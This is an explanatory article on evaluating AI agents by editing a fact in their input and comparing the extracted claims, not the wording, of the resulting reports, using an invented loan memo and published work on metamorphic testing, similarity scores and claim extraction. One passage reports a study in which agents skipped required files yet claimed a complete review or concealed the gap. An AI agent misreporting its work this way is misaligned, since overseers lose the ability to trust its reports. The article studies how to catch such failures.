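# Comparing claims instead of words when an AI agent's input is changed

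## Changing an input to test whether an agent's conclusions follow from it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as opening files, searching and calculating, and often ends by writing a report. One way to check the report is to change a fact in the material the agent worked from, run the agent again and compare the two reports. Many researchers call this change a perturbation, but a plainer word is *edit*. Conclusions that rest on the edited fact should change in a predictable way, and the others should stay the same.

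An agent can copy a new name and a new figure into its old report, so that the second report differs from the first in many places but contains no new conclusion. Claims are therefore a better unit of comparison than words. A *claim* is one statement from the report that a reader can judge on its own, including a number or a decision.

### Why a pair of reports is easier to judge than one

Most people who receive an expert report cannot tell whether it is right, and they may trust it anyway. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), non-experts could not reliably tell doctors' medical answers from AI-written ones. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and many were inclined to follow the harmful advice in them. Having a second AI model check the report may not solve this. *DEER*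 (2025), a benchmark for agents that write expert-level reports, gives its evaluators a specialist's written guidance for each task because non-experts, including AI judges, may miss subtle errors in the field.

A careful-looking report does not show that the agent read its material. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

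To check two reports against each other, a reader needs to know how the right answers to the two inputs must relate, which is often less than knowing the answers themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes this argument for models whose skill may exceed that of any human judge. In a hypothetical example adapted from the paper, a forecasting model puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50% and its chance of surviving the group stage at 40%. A reader who knows nothing about the squad can see that at least one forecast is wrong, though not which, because a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage.

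Fluri and colleagues write the general rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

The x's are inputs and f is the model. P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify. When P holds, the relation Q must hold between the correct answers, so the model's answers must satisfy Q too. Checking this doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the test works even on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. Any amateur knows that rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

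A broken rule shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but a model can follow every rule and still be wrong, for example by overrating Argentina in both forecasts. Someone must also know what effect the edit should have. Simple arithmetic and a written rule are enough in the lending example below, but medicine requires more expertise. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) changed single facts in cancer patients' records and fixed the expected change in treatment before running any model, but independent clinicians had not yet vetted those expectations. An expert can state once how two reports should relate, and others can then apply that relation many times without needing an expert to judge each report.

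### From software testing to language models

Software testers had the same difficulty long before language models. A test oracle is a means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) describe a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that the path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two points, run the program again and compare the distances. The tester can also pick a point along the path and run the program on each of the two parts, whose lengths must add up to the length of the whole path. Chen and colleagues named the technique metamorphic testing because new test cases evolve from old ones.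 The rule that links the outputs is now called a metamorphic relation.

Tax software is a closer precedent for the lending memo. Working out one person's correct tax return takes accounting and legal expertise, as Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, observe, but two taxpayers who differ in a known respect are much easier to compare. One of their relations concerns two people who differ only in age:

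(x ≡ₐgₑ y) ∧ (x.age ≥ y.age) ⇒ F(x) ≥ F(y)

The first term means that x and y agree in everything except age, and F is the federal tax return that the software computes. The older person's return must therefore be at least as large as the younger person's. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 relations for the tax year 2020, and generated tens of thousands of random test cases for an open-source program, OpenTaxSolver. The program's 2020 version failed every test of one relation, about a tax credit for people on low and moderate incomes, because it did not properly check a married couple's income against the credit's ceiling of $56,844. When a program reads a figure but ignores the limit that applies to it, the error can be invisible in any single return.

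Two 2020 papers brought the idea into language processing in different forms. One of them, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), introduced CheckList, a test method that takes two of its test types from metamorphic testing. In an invariance test, the edit should not change the model's answer. For example, replacing one place name with another in a message to an airline should not affect whether the model classes the message as positive or negative. Google's commercial model failed 20.8% of those tests. In a directional expectation test, the answer may change in only one direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to the message must not make its rating more positive. The same model failed 34.6% of tests of that sort. Neither type of test requires labelled messages.

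Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did use labels. They had experts make small changes by hand to existing test questions, usually changing the right answer. For example, a true caption for a photograph of two chow dogs face to face becomes false when "cats" replaces "chow dogs". A model passes only if it answers every item in such a contrast set correctly. Across ten datasets, models scored lower on the altered questions than on the originals, by as much as 25% in some cases. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the original datasets, which let models do well by following simple rules that had little to do with the task. They also state that contrast sets can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model has the ability in question, which is the same limit that applied to the chess engine.

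The approach has since spread widely. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies, including some on autonomous agents. The relations in these studies specify whether a change to the input should preserve some property of the output or change it predictably. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses relations of the first kind, for instance by paraphrasing a science problem or reordering its facts. When an agent takes actions, testers can sometimes compare runs without comparing their wording. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the end states of two runs, such as whether both left the same meeting booked. An agent that writes a report leaves no such end state. Its conclusions are in the text, mixed with what it copied from the input, so testers have to separate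 the two.

### One loan and three possible second memos

Banks already let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). A loan memo sets out a borrower's finances and recommends whether to lend. In an invented example, a borrower called Halden Foods has debt of $60m and earnings of $20m, and the bank will not lend to a firm whose debt exceeds 4.0 times its earnings. The agent reads the file and writes a memo that makes seven claims.

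The edit changes the firm's name to Marlow Foods and cuts its earnings from $20m to $12m. Debt stays at $60m, so the ratio of debt to earnings rises from 3.0 to 5.0. That is over the limit, so the bank should decline the loan. The table gives the first memo and three memos that an agent might write from the edited file.

| Claim | First memo | Echoing memo | Partial memo | Revised memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
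| 1. Borrower | Halden Foods | Marlow Foods | Marlow Foods | Marlow Foods |
| 2. Earnings | $20m | $12m | $12m | $12m |
| 3. Debt | $60m | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| 4. Debt relative to earnings | 3.0 times | 3.0 times | 5.0 times | 5.0 times |
| 5. Limit of 4.0 times | within it | within it | within it | over it |
| 6. Decision | approve | approve | approve | decline |
| 7. Sales | through supermarkets | through supermarkets | through supermarkets | through supermarkets |

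Every claim in the first memo is correct, and the memo is the same in all three cases. A grader who saw only that memo could not tell an agent that calculates from one that approves every food company in the same words.

Of the two changes, only the cut in earnings matters for the loan. Only renaming the firm would be a *null edit*, a change that should leave every conclusion the same, like paraphrasing the file or reordering the rows of its accounts. When combined with the cut in earnings, the new name gives the agent one more detail to copy.

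The edit should not affect all seven claims in the same way. The names used here for the kinds of claim are only for explanation, and published studies use their own terms. Claims 1, 2 and 3 are *restating claims*, which only repeat a fact given in the input. Claims 4, 5 and 6 are *dependent claims*, which the agent infers or calculates from the altered fact and should therefore reconsider after the edit. They form a chain in which the ratio comes from the earnings, the verdict on the limit comes from the ratio, and the decision comes from the verdict. Claim 7 is an *independent claim*, because neither the name nor the earnings bears on where the firm sells its food. A claim can be both restating and independent, like claim 3, which repeats the file's debt figure, and the edit doesn't change that figure.

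In the echoing memo, only claims 1 and 2 differ from the first memo, and both differences are *echo*, a change that only repeats the new detail from the input. Claims 4, 5 and 6 are *carried-over claims*, which are dependent claims that stay the same, apart from any swapped names or figures, when they should have changed. A swapped name can change a sentence without changing the decision in it. For example, if the decision had read "approve the loan to Halden Foods", the echoing memo would contain "approve the loan to Marlow Foods".

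The partial memo has the correct ratio. The figure 5.0 appears nowhere in the edited file, so the agent must have worked it out or guessed it. The change therefore counts as a *substantive revision*, a change in what a dependent claim asserts beyond the swapped detail. But the agent still carried over claims 5 and 6, so in this memo debt of 5.0 times earnings falls within a limit of 4.0. The correction reaches the end of the chain only in the revised memo.

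A banker would catch these slips in such a short memo without a second run. A real memo may be forty pages long, with adjustments to earnings that only a credit analyst could argue about. Without knowing which adjustments are right, its reader can still tell that the ratio cannot stay at 3.0 when earnings fall by 40% and debt does not fall, as long as the agent makes the same adjustments in both runs.

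The size of the edit also matters. With earnings of $16m, the ratio would be 3.75 and approval would still be the right decision. The loan breaks the limit only when earnings drop below $15m, so an unchanged decision counts against the agent only if the edit lowers earnings that far. An unchanged ratio counts against the agent after any cut.

Comparing only the decisions would be simpler, but it would treat the echoing memo and the partial memo as equal because both end in approval, even though one agent got as far as the right ratio and the other calculated nothing new. Reasons can also change while the decision stays the same. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, built 8,373 matched pairs from real mortgage applications. The applicant and finances were the same in both versions of a pair, but one version placed the home in a neighbourhood where minority residents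 were concentrated and the other in a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income. Four language models approved or denied each version and chose their reasons for denial from nine standard codes. One of the models, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at almost identical rates, but when it denied both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. Those reasons tell applicants what to fix before they apply again, so a longer list is itself a burden, and one that can't be detected by comparing approval rates.

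## What word-level comparison measures, and what masking repairs

The simplest way to compare two memos is to line up their words and count those that differ. The Unix program diff does this for the lines of two files. Murata and Isahara's *Using the DIFF Command for Natural Language Processing* applies diff to ordinary prose by putting each word on its own line. Given "I go to school" and "I go to university", diff matches the first three words and reports "school" and "university" as the difference.

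To do this, diff finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Words left over in the first text count as deletions, and words left over in the second count as insertions. For texts of n and m words, the smallest number of deletions and insertions that turns one into the other is

n + m − 2 × LCS

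This number is one form of edit distance. The word counts below use another form, which counts replacing one word with another as a single change.

Suppose two agents each write a 100-word memo on the loan to Halden Foods, before and after the edit that renames the firm and cuts its earnings. Agent One names the firm eight times. In its second memo, it replaces "Halden" with "Marlow" each time and updates the earnings figure, so 9 words change. Agent Two names the firm once and revises its conclusions. Its second memo has a new name, earnings figure, ratio, verdict and decision, so 5 words change. The diff ranks Agent One as nearly twice as responsive, although it calculated nothing new and would have the bank make a bad loan. The ranking depends on how often each agent repeats the firm's name, which is a matter of style.

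### Similarity scores and masking

Researchers usually report a similarity score instead of a count of changed words. Two common scores come from tasks in which a person had written the text for comparison. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced ROUGE-L and three related measures for scoring machine-written summaries against human ones. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed BLEU for machine translation. BLEU counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that two texts share. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

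BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is roughly the share of n-grams in the machine's text that also occur in the human text, and BP lowers the score of a text that is too short. One changed word can stop up to four 4-grams from matching, so BLEU falls faster than ROUGE-L when changes are scattered through a text, as when a repeated name is replaced.

Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, adapted both scores to pairs of outputs from the same model. For two outputs Y′ and Y″, the ROUGE-L version is

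r′ = LCS(Y′, Y″) / length of Y′

r″ = LCS(Y′, Y″) / length of Y″

score = 2r′r″ / (r′ + r″)

averaged over all the pairs. For BLEU, Bouchard computes the score in both directions and keeps the lower one.

To test fairness, Bouchard compares a model's outputs for two prompts that differ only in words referring to a protected attribute such as sex. In many tasks, the outputs should be equivalent. In Bouchard's example, a model answers one prompt with "then he drove his car to work" and the other with "then she drove her car to work". The answers are effectively identical, but their ROUGE-L score is only 0.71 because they share five of their seven words. Bouchard therefore tells users to mask the protected-attribute words in both outputs before computing ROUGE-L or BLEU. Masking "he", "she", "his" and "her" in this example raises the ROUGE-L score to 1.

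The same step works on the lending memos, though Bouchard did not design it for them. The tester replaces both firm names with one placeholder and both earnings figures with another. The counts of changed words go from 9 and 5 to 0 and 3, which reverses the ranking. The table applies the published formulas to the invented memos, assuming that the changed words are new to the memo, at least four words apart and not close to either end.

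| Measure | Agent One (echoes) | Agent Two (revises) |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 9 | 5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| BLEU | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Words changed, masked | 0 | 3 |
| ROUGE-L, masked | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| BLEU, masked | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The score to aim for differs between the two settings. Bouchard's edits are mostly null edits, so a fair model should score close to 1 after masking. An agent that scores exactly 1 on the lending edit has carried over every conclusion, including any the edit should have changed. Testers have to judge separately what score an edit should produce, even in fairness testing, because clinical advice, as Bouchard notes, may legitimately differ between men and women.

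### Where masking fails

Masking removes only the words on the tester's list, and an agent rarely writes the same sentences on two runs. Bouchard tested five models on open-ended prompts such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as", and the paired answers had ROUGE-L scores of 0.20 to 0.29. Bouchard takes these low scores as a sign that the models treat the groups differently, but two answers to the same open-ended prompt might also share few words, so the scores alone can't confirm this. On summaries of conversations, where the source text restricts what a model can write, the scores were 0.59 to 0.64.

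When text is reworded, a diff can misreport which words replaced which, as well as how much changed. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, gives the example of a writer who changes "went on to conduct" to "performed". A diff based on the LCS reports the old phrase as one deletion and doesn't show that "performed" replaced "conduct". A diff can also overstate the change when text moves, because the LCS must keep the words in order. If an agent moves a 20-word sentence from the end of a 100-word memo to the beginning, the diff reports 20 deletions and 20 insertions, though every claim is the same.

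A mask can also miss aliases. If Agent One writes "Halden" five times and "HF" three times, and its second memo has "Marlow" and "MF" instead, masking only the full names leaves three changed words. Agent Two has the same score, so the echoing agent and the revising agent are tied. A mask may also miss the earnings if they appear as "$12m" in one place and "twelve million dollars" in another. Bouchard reports the same difficulty with lists of protected-attribute words, which vary between languages and cultures and hardly exist for attributes such as age or disability. A list can also be too broad. Masking the bare numbers 20 and 12 would hide a decision to shorten the loan from 20 months to 12.

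Even with a perfect mask, word-level comparison gives every remaining word the same weight. Suppose the only change in a 100-word memo is that "should approve the loan" becomes "should not approve the loan". The ROUGE-L score is 0.995. Replacing one "the" with "this" instead would give 0.990, so the harmless change lowers the score slightly more than the reversal does.

This also happens in practice. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) reports on a score that used shared vocabulary to rate how well evidence supported a claim. Claims that the evidence contradicted scored 0.890 on average, while claims that it supported scored 0.780. The 105 test claims were designed to be difficult, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary text. But it came from changes to details such as numbers, dates and names, which are common in loan memos. Changing one of these can reverse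 a statement while leaving nearly all of its words in place.

### What embeddings add and miss

An embedding copes better with rewording. It is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. In Bouchard's experiments, GPT-4o's paired summaries of conversations had a ROUGE-L score of 0.59 but a cosine similarity of 0.90.

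Cosine similarity still depends heavily on wording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one sentence raised it to 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check that a working agent system used to decide whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The check raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarm for any of them. One rewrite replaced "withhold" with "administer" in an instruction about a study drug for participants with chest tightness, and it scored 0.96. The similarity score did worst on rewrites that weakened "must"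 to "should" or changed a quantity.

This is partly because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the sentence when they restate it in fresh words. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a full restatement about 6%. Frias therefore built 80 pairs in which versions with the same meaning and versions with the opposite meaning overlapped equally with the original. When that overlap was high, the two best of nine embedding set-ups scored a paraphrase above a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Across all the pairs, the set-up used in the audited system did about as well as guessing.

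Some embeddings do capture reversals, but a tester who compares two memos cannot hold their word overlap constant. Frias tried to correct for overlap with a formula that used both word overlap and cosine similarity. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the formula scored 75% on one set of rewrites and 53% on another set from a separate writing session. Each condition had only ten pairs, labeled by one person, so the exact percentages could easily shift. The formula's failure on new texts still suggests that a cutoff tuned on one batch of memos may not be reliable on the next.

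### Finding where the meaning differs

A single score for a whole memo doesn't show which sentence changed. Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, defined a harder task that they call a semantic diff. A model must rate each word by how much it contributes to a difference in meaning between two texts. Their best method computes an embedding h for every word in its context and looks for the closest match in the other text, B:

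diff(aᵢ) = 1 − max cos(h(aᵢ), h(bⱼ)), over all words bⱼ in B

A word with no close counterpart gets a high rating. Vamvas and Sennrich measured how closely the order of the ratings matched the order of human labels, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The method scored 64.4 on pairs of English sentences. The score fell to 56.9 after they added paraphrases, joined the sentences into short documents and shuffled their order, and to 33.5 when, on top of those changes, one of the documents was in another language.

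Those documents were artificial. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *SwissGov-RSD*, collected 224 real ones from Swiss government websites, each in English, German, French and Italian. The versions differ because of translation errors or because someone updated one and not the others. In one case, a paragraph about locating emergency calls from smartphones appears on the German page but not the English one. Students marked the passages that differed and graded each difference from 1, a minor detail, to 5, a completely different meaning. They marked about 10% to 17% of the words. For each language pair, two students also marked the same 25 documents, which shows how far people agree on the task.

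| Agreement with human labels | English–German | English–French | English–Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 56.1 | 43.6 | 65.1 |
| Word matching, best embedding model | 20.6 | 12.1 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o, shown three examples | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on artificial pairs | 3.9 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| The same trained model, tested on artificial pairs | 81.6 | 79.9 | 78.2 |

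The language models tended to miss differences, most noticeably towards the end of a document. These scores probably understate how well models would compare loan memos, because an agent writes both memos in the same language, and in the earlier study the change of language caused most of the drop. Models newer than the GPT-4o generation may also do better. The last two rows of the table are more worrying. A model that scored about 80 on artificial differences scored below 6 on real ones, so a comparison tool that passes on constructed examples may still fail on the reports it was built for.

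Some differences between statements can't be located in individual words. Vamvas and Sennrich mention "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which contain exactly the same words and differ only as whole statements.

### Surface edits and edits of meaning

Researchers who study revision have long sorted changes by how they affect meaning. Lan and colleagues trace the practice to a 1981 scheme by Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte, which separated surface changes from changes to content, and they compare two dozen later or contemporary schemes. In a typical version, corrections to grammar, spelling and formatting are surface edits, while adding information, correcting a fact and removing redundant material are edits of meaning. Most of these studies rely on people to label the edits, because the purpose of an edit is seldom explicit in the text.

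Such a scheme can separate a reworded memo from one with new content, which a diff cannot do. It cannot separate echo from substantive revision, because replacing $20m with $12m and replacing "approve" with "decline" both change what a sentence asserts. To tell them apart, a tester has to look at the edited file, which contains the $12m figure but no decision.

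## Extracting claims, numbers and decisions from each output

To compare two memos by their conclusions, a tester first has to turn each memo into a list of claims, usually with a language model that follows written instructions. Most published extractors come from fact-checking, where a program splits a long answer into claims and looks for evidence on each one. These extractors are designed to find statements that evidence can prove or disprove, but a loan memo also contains a recommendation, so testers have to adapt them first.

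Claims are easier to judge consistently than sentences. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade the same texts for accuracy. The models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences, probably because one sentence can contain both a correct claim and a wrong one.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

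Suppose the first memo on Halden Foods has this passage under the heading "Financial position": "The firm owes $60m. This is 3.0 times its annual earnings and within our limit of 4.0 times, so we recommend the loan." The memo's summary also has the line "Debt: 3.0 times earnings".

The extractor first selects the text that asserts something, which excludes the heading. It then replaces "the firm" with Halden Foods, "this" with the firm's debt and "our" with the bank's. Next it splits the second sentence, which makes three claims. Finally it removes the line from the summary, because that claim is already on the list. Four claims remain:

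- Halden Foods owes $60m.
- Halden Foods' debt is 3.0 times its annual earnings.
- Halden Foods' debt is within the bank's limit of 4.0 times annual earnings.
- The bank should approve the loan to Halden Foods.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a similar extractor called Claimify. It splits a text into sentences and gives the model each one with some of the sentences around it. In the selection stage, the model keeps the sentence, drops it or cuts any unverifiable parts. For example, when a sentence describes a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations a second, the model removes "mind blowing" and keeps the figure.

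The disambiguation stage handles words with unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and grammar that allows two readings. For example, a sentence saying that AI has "advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company benefited in both fields or in only one. If most readers would agree on the meaning from context, the model rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. Otherwise Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. Claimify runs the model three times for both selection and disambiguation, and a sentence moves on only if it passes in at least two runs.

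In the last stage, decomposition, the model splits each sentence into claims that make sense alone. It puts any context it adds in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark these words as inferred and so less reliable than the rest.

Dropping ambiguous sentences suits fact-checking, where a wrong reading leads to a wrong verdict, but it is riskier when comparing memos. If one memo states a claim clearly and the other states it ambiguously, the claim ends up on only one list and looks like a change. A tester can avoid this by keeping ambiguous sentences and marking them.

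Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Their main check was *entailment*, meaning that a claim must be true if its source text is true. The source text entailed 99.0% of Claimify's 12,406 claims. In deciding which sentences contained a factual claim, Claimify matched human labels 91.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the next best method. Removing the selection stage lowered the score for keeping verifiable details and leaving out the rest from 83.7 to 54.4 out of 100, while removing disambiguation lowered it only to 75.9. Selection therefore contributes most to Claimify's results, but a tester of loan memos has to rewrite that stage because it discards recommendations.

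Removing duplicates can also delete claims that differ in meaning. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a system for checking and repairing lists of claims, treats two claims as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.92. Tran, Mai and Le note that "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can score about 0.94. Frias's reversed instructions, described earlier, could score higher still. If a memo puts debt within the limit on one page and over it on another, this rule could delete one of the claims and hide the contradiction. It is safer to merge two claims only if each entails the other.

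### A fixed record for each claim

Two sentences can make the same claim in different words, so claims are easier to compare when each is stored in fixed fields instead of as a sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core statement made of a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches each qualification to it as a separate labelled item. In the paper's example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments," the core is that France has a population of 64.5 million, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers.

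Two older extractors handle this sentence less well. RefChecker puts the year and the exclusion in separate statements, so the population figure appears without them. VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong. With TriQua, a checker can mark the year as wrong and the population as right. Likewise, if an edit to the input changes only the year of the accounts, a tester can see that the qualifier changed and the core did not.

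The record below applies this idea to the lending memo. Its eight fields are an illustration, not a published standard. The last column shows how the decision would look if the agent had written "approve, provided that earnings hold".

| Field | Ratio | Decision | Decision with a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Halden Foods' debt | loan to Halden Foods | loan to Halden Foods |
| Relation | size relative to annual earnings | recommended action | recommended action |
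| Value | 3.0 | approve | approve |
| Unit | times | none | none |
| Conditions | none | none | earnings hold |
| Negation | no | no | no |
| Degree of certainty | stated as fact | firm | firm |
| Type | number | decision | decision |

Only the subject fields change in the echoing memo, while the values also change in the revised memo. Unlike word-level scores, the record also gives small words their proper weight. Adding "not" to the decision changes the negation field of the most important claim. Testers need a convention for such cases, such as always storing "should not approve" as "decline", so that the same decision doesn't produce two different records.

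### How finely to split

An extractor that splits "approve, provided that earnings hold" into the smallest possible parts might return "the bank should approve the loan" and "earnings will hold". The first claim is stronger than what the agent wrote, and the second turns an assumption into a forecast. Suppose the agent writes "approve, provided that earnings recover to $15m" after its input is edited. If the extractor loses the conditions, it returns the same unconditional approval for both memos, and the tester misses the new requirement.

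Some quality checks encourage this mistake. CREDENCE counts a claim as insufficiently split if it contains an adverbial clause, such as one that begins with "because" or "provided that". One of its examples splits "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into a claim about the crash and a claim about the website. The result passes the checks for splitting and for keeping every name and number, but neither claim states that the crash caused the outage. Tran and colleagues also found that enforced splitting could break up good claims from a strong model, so their system leaves a list of claims unchanged if it passes all the checks at the first attempt.

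Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) take more care with such links in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. Before their model splits a sentence, it must list the relations the claims need to preserve, such as cause, time, comparison and negation.

Splitting also has no natural stopping point. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags splits into one claim for each state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". Methods stop at very different points. The four methods they compared produced between 7,420 and 27,717 claims from the Copilot answers. In the tests by Magomere and colleagues, the average number of claims per input ranged from 1.66 to 22.92. FActScore, the method with the highest average, covered the content well, but annotators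 who did not know which method had produced each list found that its claims nearly always overlapped. Some were trivial, such as the claim that 12 February 2025 is a date.

These choices affect every percentage a tester calculates. In the partial memo, the agent revised only the ratio, which is one of three dependent claims, or 33%. Suppose the memo also notes that earnings are a fifth of debt. An extractor that lists this separately counts two revised claims out of four, or 50%. If the extractor instead splits the decision into "approve the loan" and "approve the full amount", it counts one out of four, or 25%. The agent's reasoning is the same in all three cases. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies split claims in the same way.

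### Numbers

The extractor should record each number with its unit, scale and period. It should store "$12m", "twelve million dollars" and "12,000" in a table headed "$ thousands" as 12,000,000 dollars. It needs the period because earnings of $3m a quarter and $12m a year may describe the same firm. A missing period is hard to detect. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, Claimify may accept a sentence that reports a fall in California's unemployment rate without a date, because no word in the sentence is ambiguous.

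Rounding can make the same result look different. If one memo gives a ratio of 2.94 and the other gives 2.9, the agent may have made the same calculation twice. The record should therefore keep each number as written, with the same number of digits, so that a later comparison can treat 2.9 as anything from 2.85 to 2.95. It should also keep both ends of a range, because replacing "between $8m and $16m" with its midpoint would make a very uncertain forecast look identical to a firm $12m. Words such as "at least" and "up to" should be kept too, since without them a limit would look like an exact figure.

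The extractor should treat percentages and percentage points as separate units. If Halden's sales are $200m, the cut in earnings from $20m to $12m lowers its profit margin from 10% to 6%. That is a fall of 4 percentage points, or 40%. An agent that writes "the margin fell by 4%" has described a fall from 10% to 9.6%. The extractor should store the agent's wording and not quietly correct it, since the error may be what the tester is looking for.

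### Implied and hedged decisions

Claimify's selection stage labels both advice to walk or use public transport and a sentence about what a medical technology "could" do as having no verifiable content. This makes sense in fact-checking, but on a loan memo it could remove the decision itself and any hedged conclusion. Testers can instruct the extractor to keep both, or to rewrite a recommendation as a verifiable fact about the document, such as "the memo recommends approval".

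An agent may also imply its decision, as in "The loan meets all our criteria and funds can be released on Monday." The extractor can record "approve" but should mark it as inferred, as Claimify does with its square brackets. If the memo discusses the risks but makes no recommendation, the extractor should record "no decision stated". A model that has to fill in every field may guess, crediting the agent with a decision it did not make.

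Hedges belong in the certainty field. If the first memo has "we recommend approval" and the second has "approval could be justified", the decision is approval in both, but the certainty is lower in the second. A coarse scale, such as firm, tentative and possible, is easier to apply consistently than a percentage.

Lists can mislead an extractor about what the agent decided. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a bullet such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be advice or a description of what a firm has done. The line that introduces the list would show which is meant, but in a long list that line may fall outside the text shown to the extractor. In a loan memo, "approve in full" may be the recommendation or one of several options that the agent considered and rejected. Showing the extractor each item's heading and introductory line reduces this risk.

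### How often extraction goes wrong

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes three scores for a list of n claims taken from a text:

correctness = (number of claims that the text entails) / n

completeness = probability that the claims together support the whole text

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

A trained model estimates the entailment in each case. It also groups overlapping claims for the third score, entropy, where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. An extractor that returns the whole text as one claim does well on correctness and completeness but has an entropy of 0. Seven claims with no overlap have an entropy of log 7, about 1.95. Entropy rises as an extractor adds distinct claims, even if the text doesn't support them. In Huang's tests, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had the highest entropy, 2.62, though the texts supported only 11% of its claims. A tester therefore has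 to read the three scores together.

CREDENCE includes a simpler check that suits documents full of figures:

entity preservation = (details in the text that appear in at least one claim) / (details in the text)

When extracting claims from 1,000 news items, four models kept an average of 82% to 95% of the names, dates, numbers, percentages and sums of money at the first attempt. The check compares exact wording, so some of the details counted as missing may only have been written differently. Asking a model to repair its own list of claims doesn't reliably help, because in about 4% of cases on another test set it left more claims that needed splitting than before.

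The most direct evidence comes from people reading the claims. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, two of the authors checked 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the answer. Thirteen (3.2%) were correct but could not be understood alone, and the extractor missed three claims. The table shows these results beside those of the other studies.

| Study | Texts | Claims faithful to the text | Claims understandable alone | Content captured |
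|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and colleagues | biographies, science and geography | 99.8% | 96.8% | all but 3 claims |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Copilot answers | 99.0% | measured differently | 87.6% of verifiable details |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 answers on varied subjects | about 98% | 94% to 95% | not measured |
| Tran and colleagues | news items | not measured | not measured | 82% to 95% of names, dates and figures |

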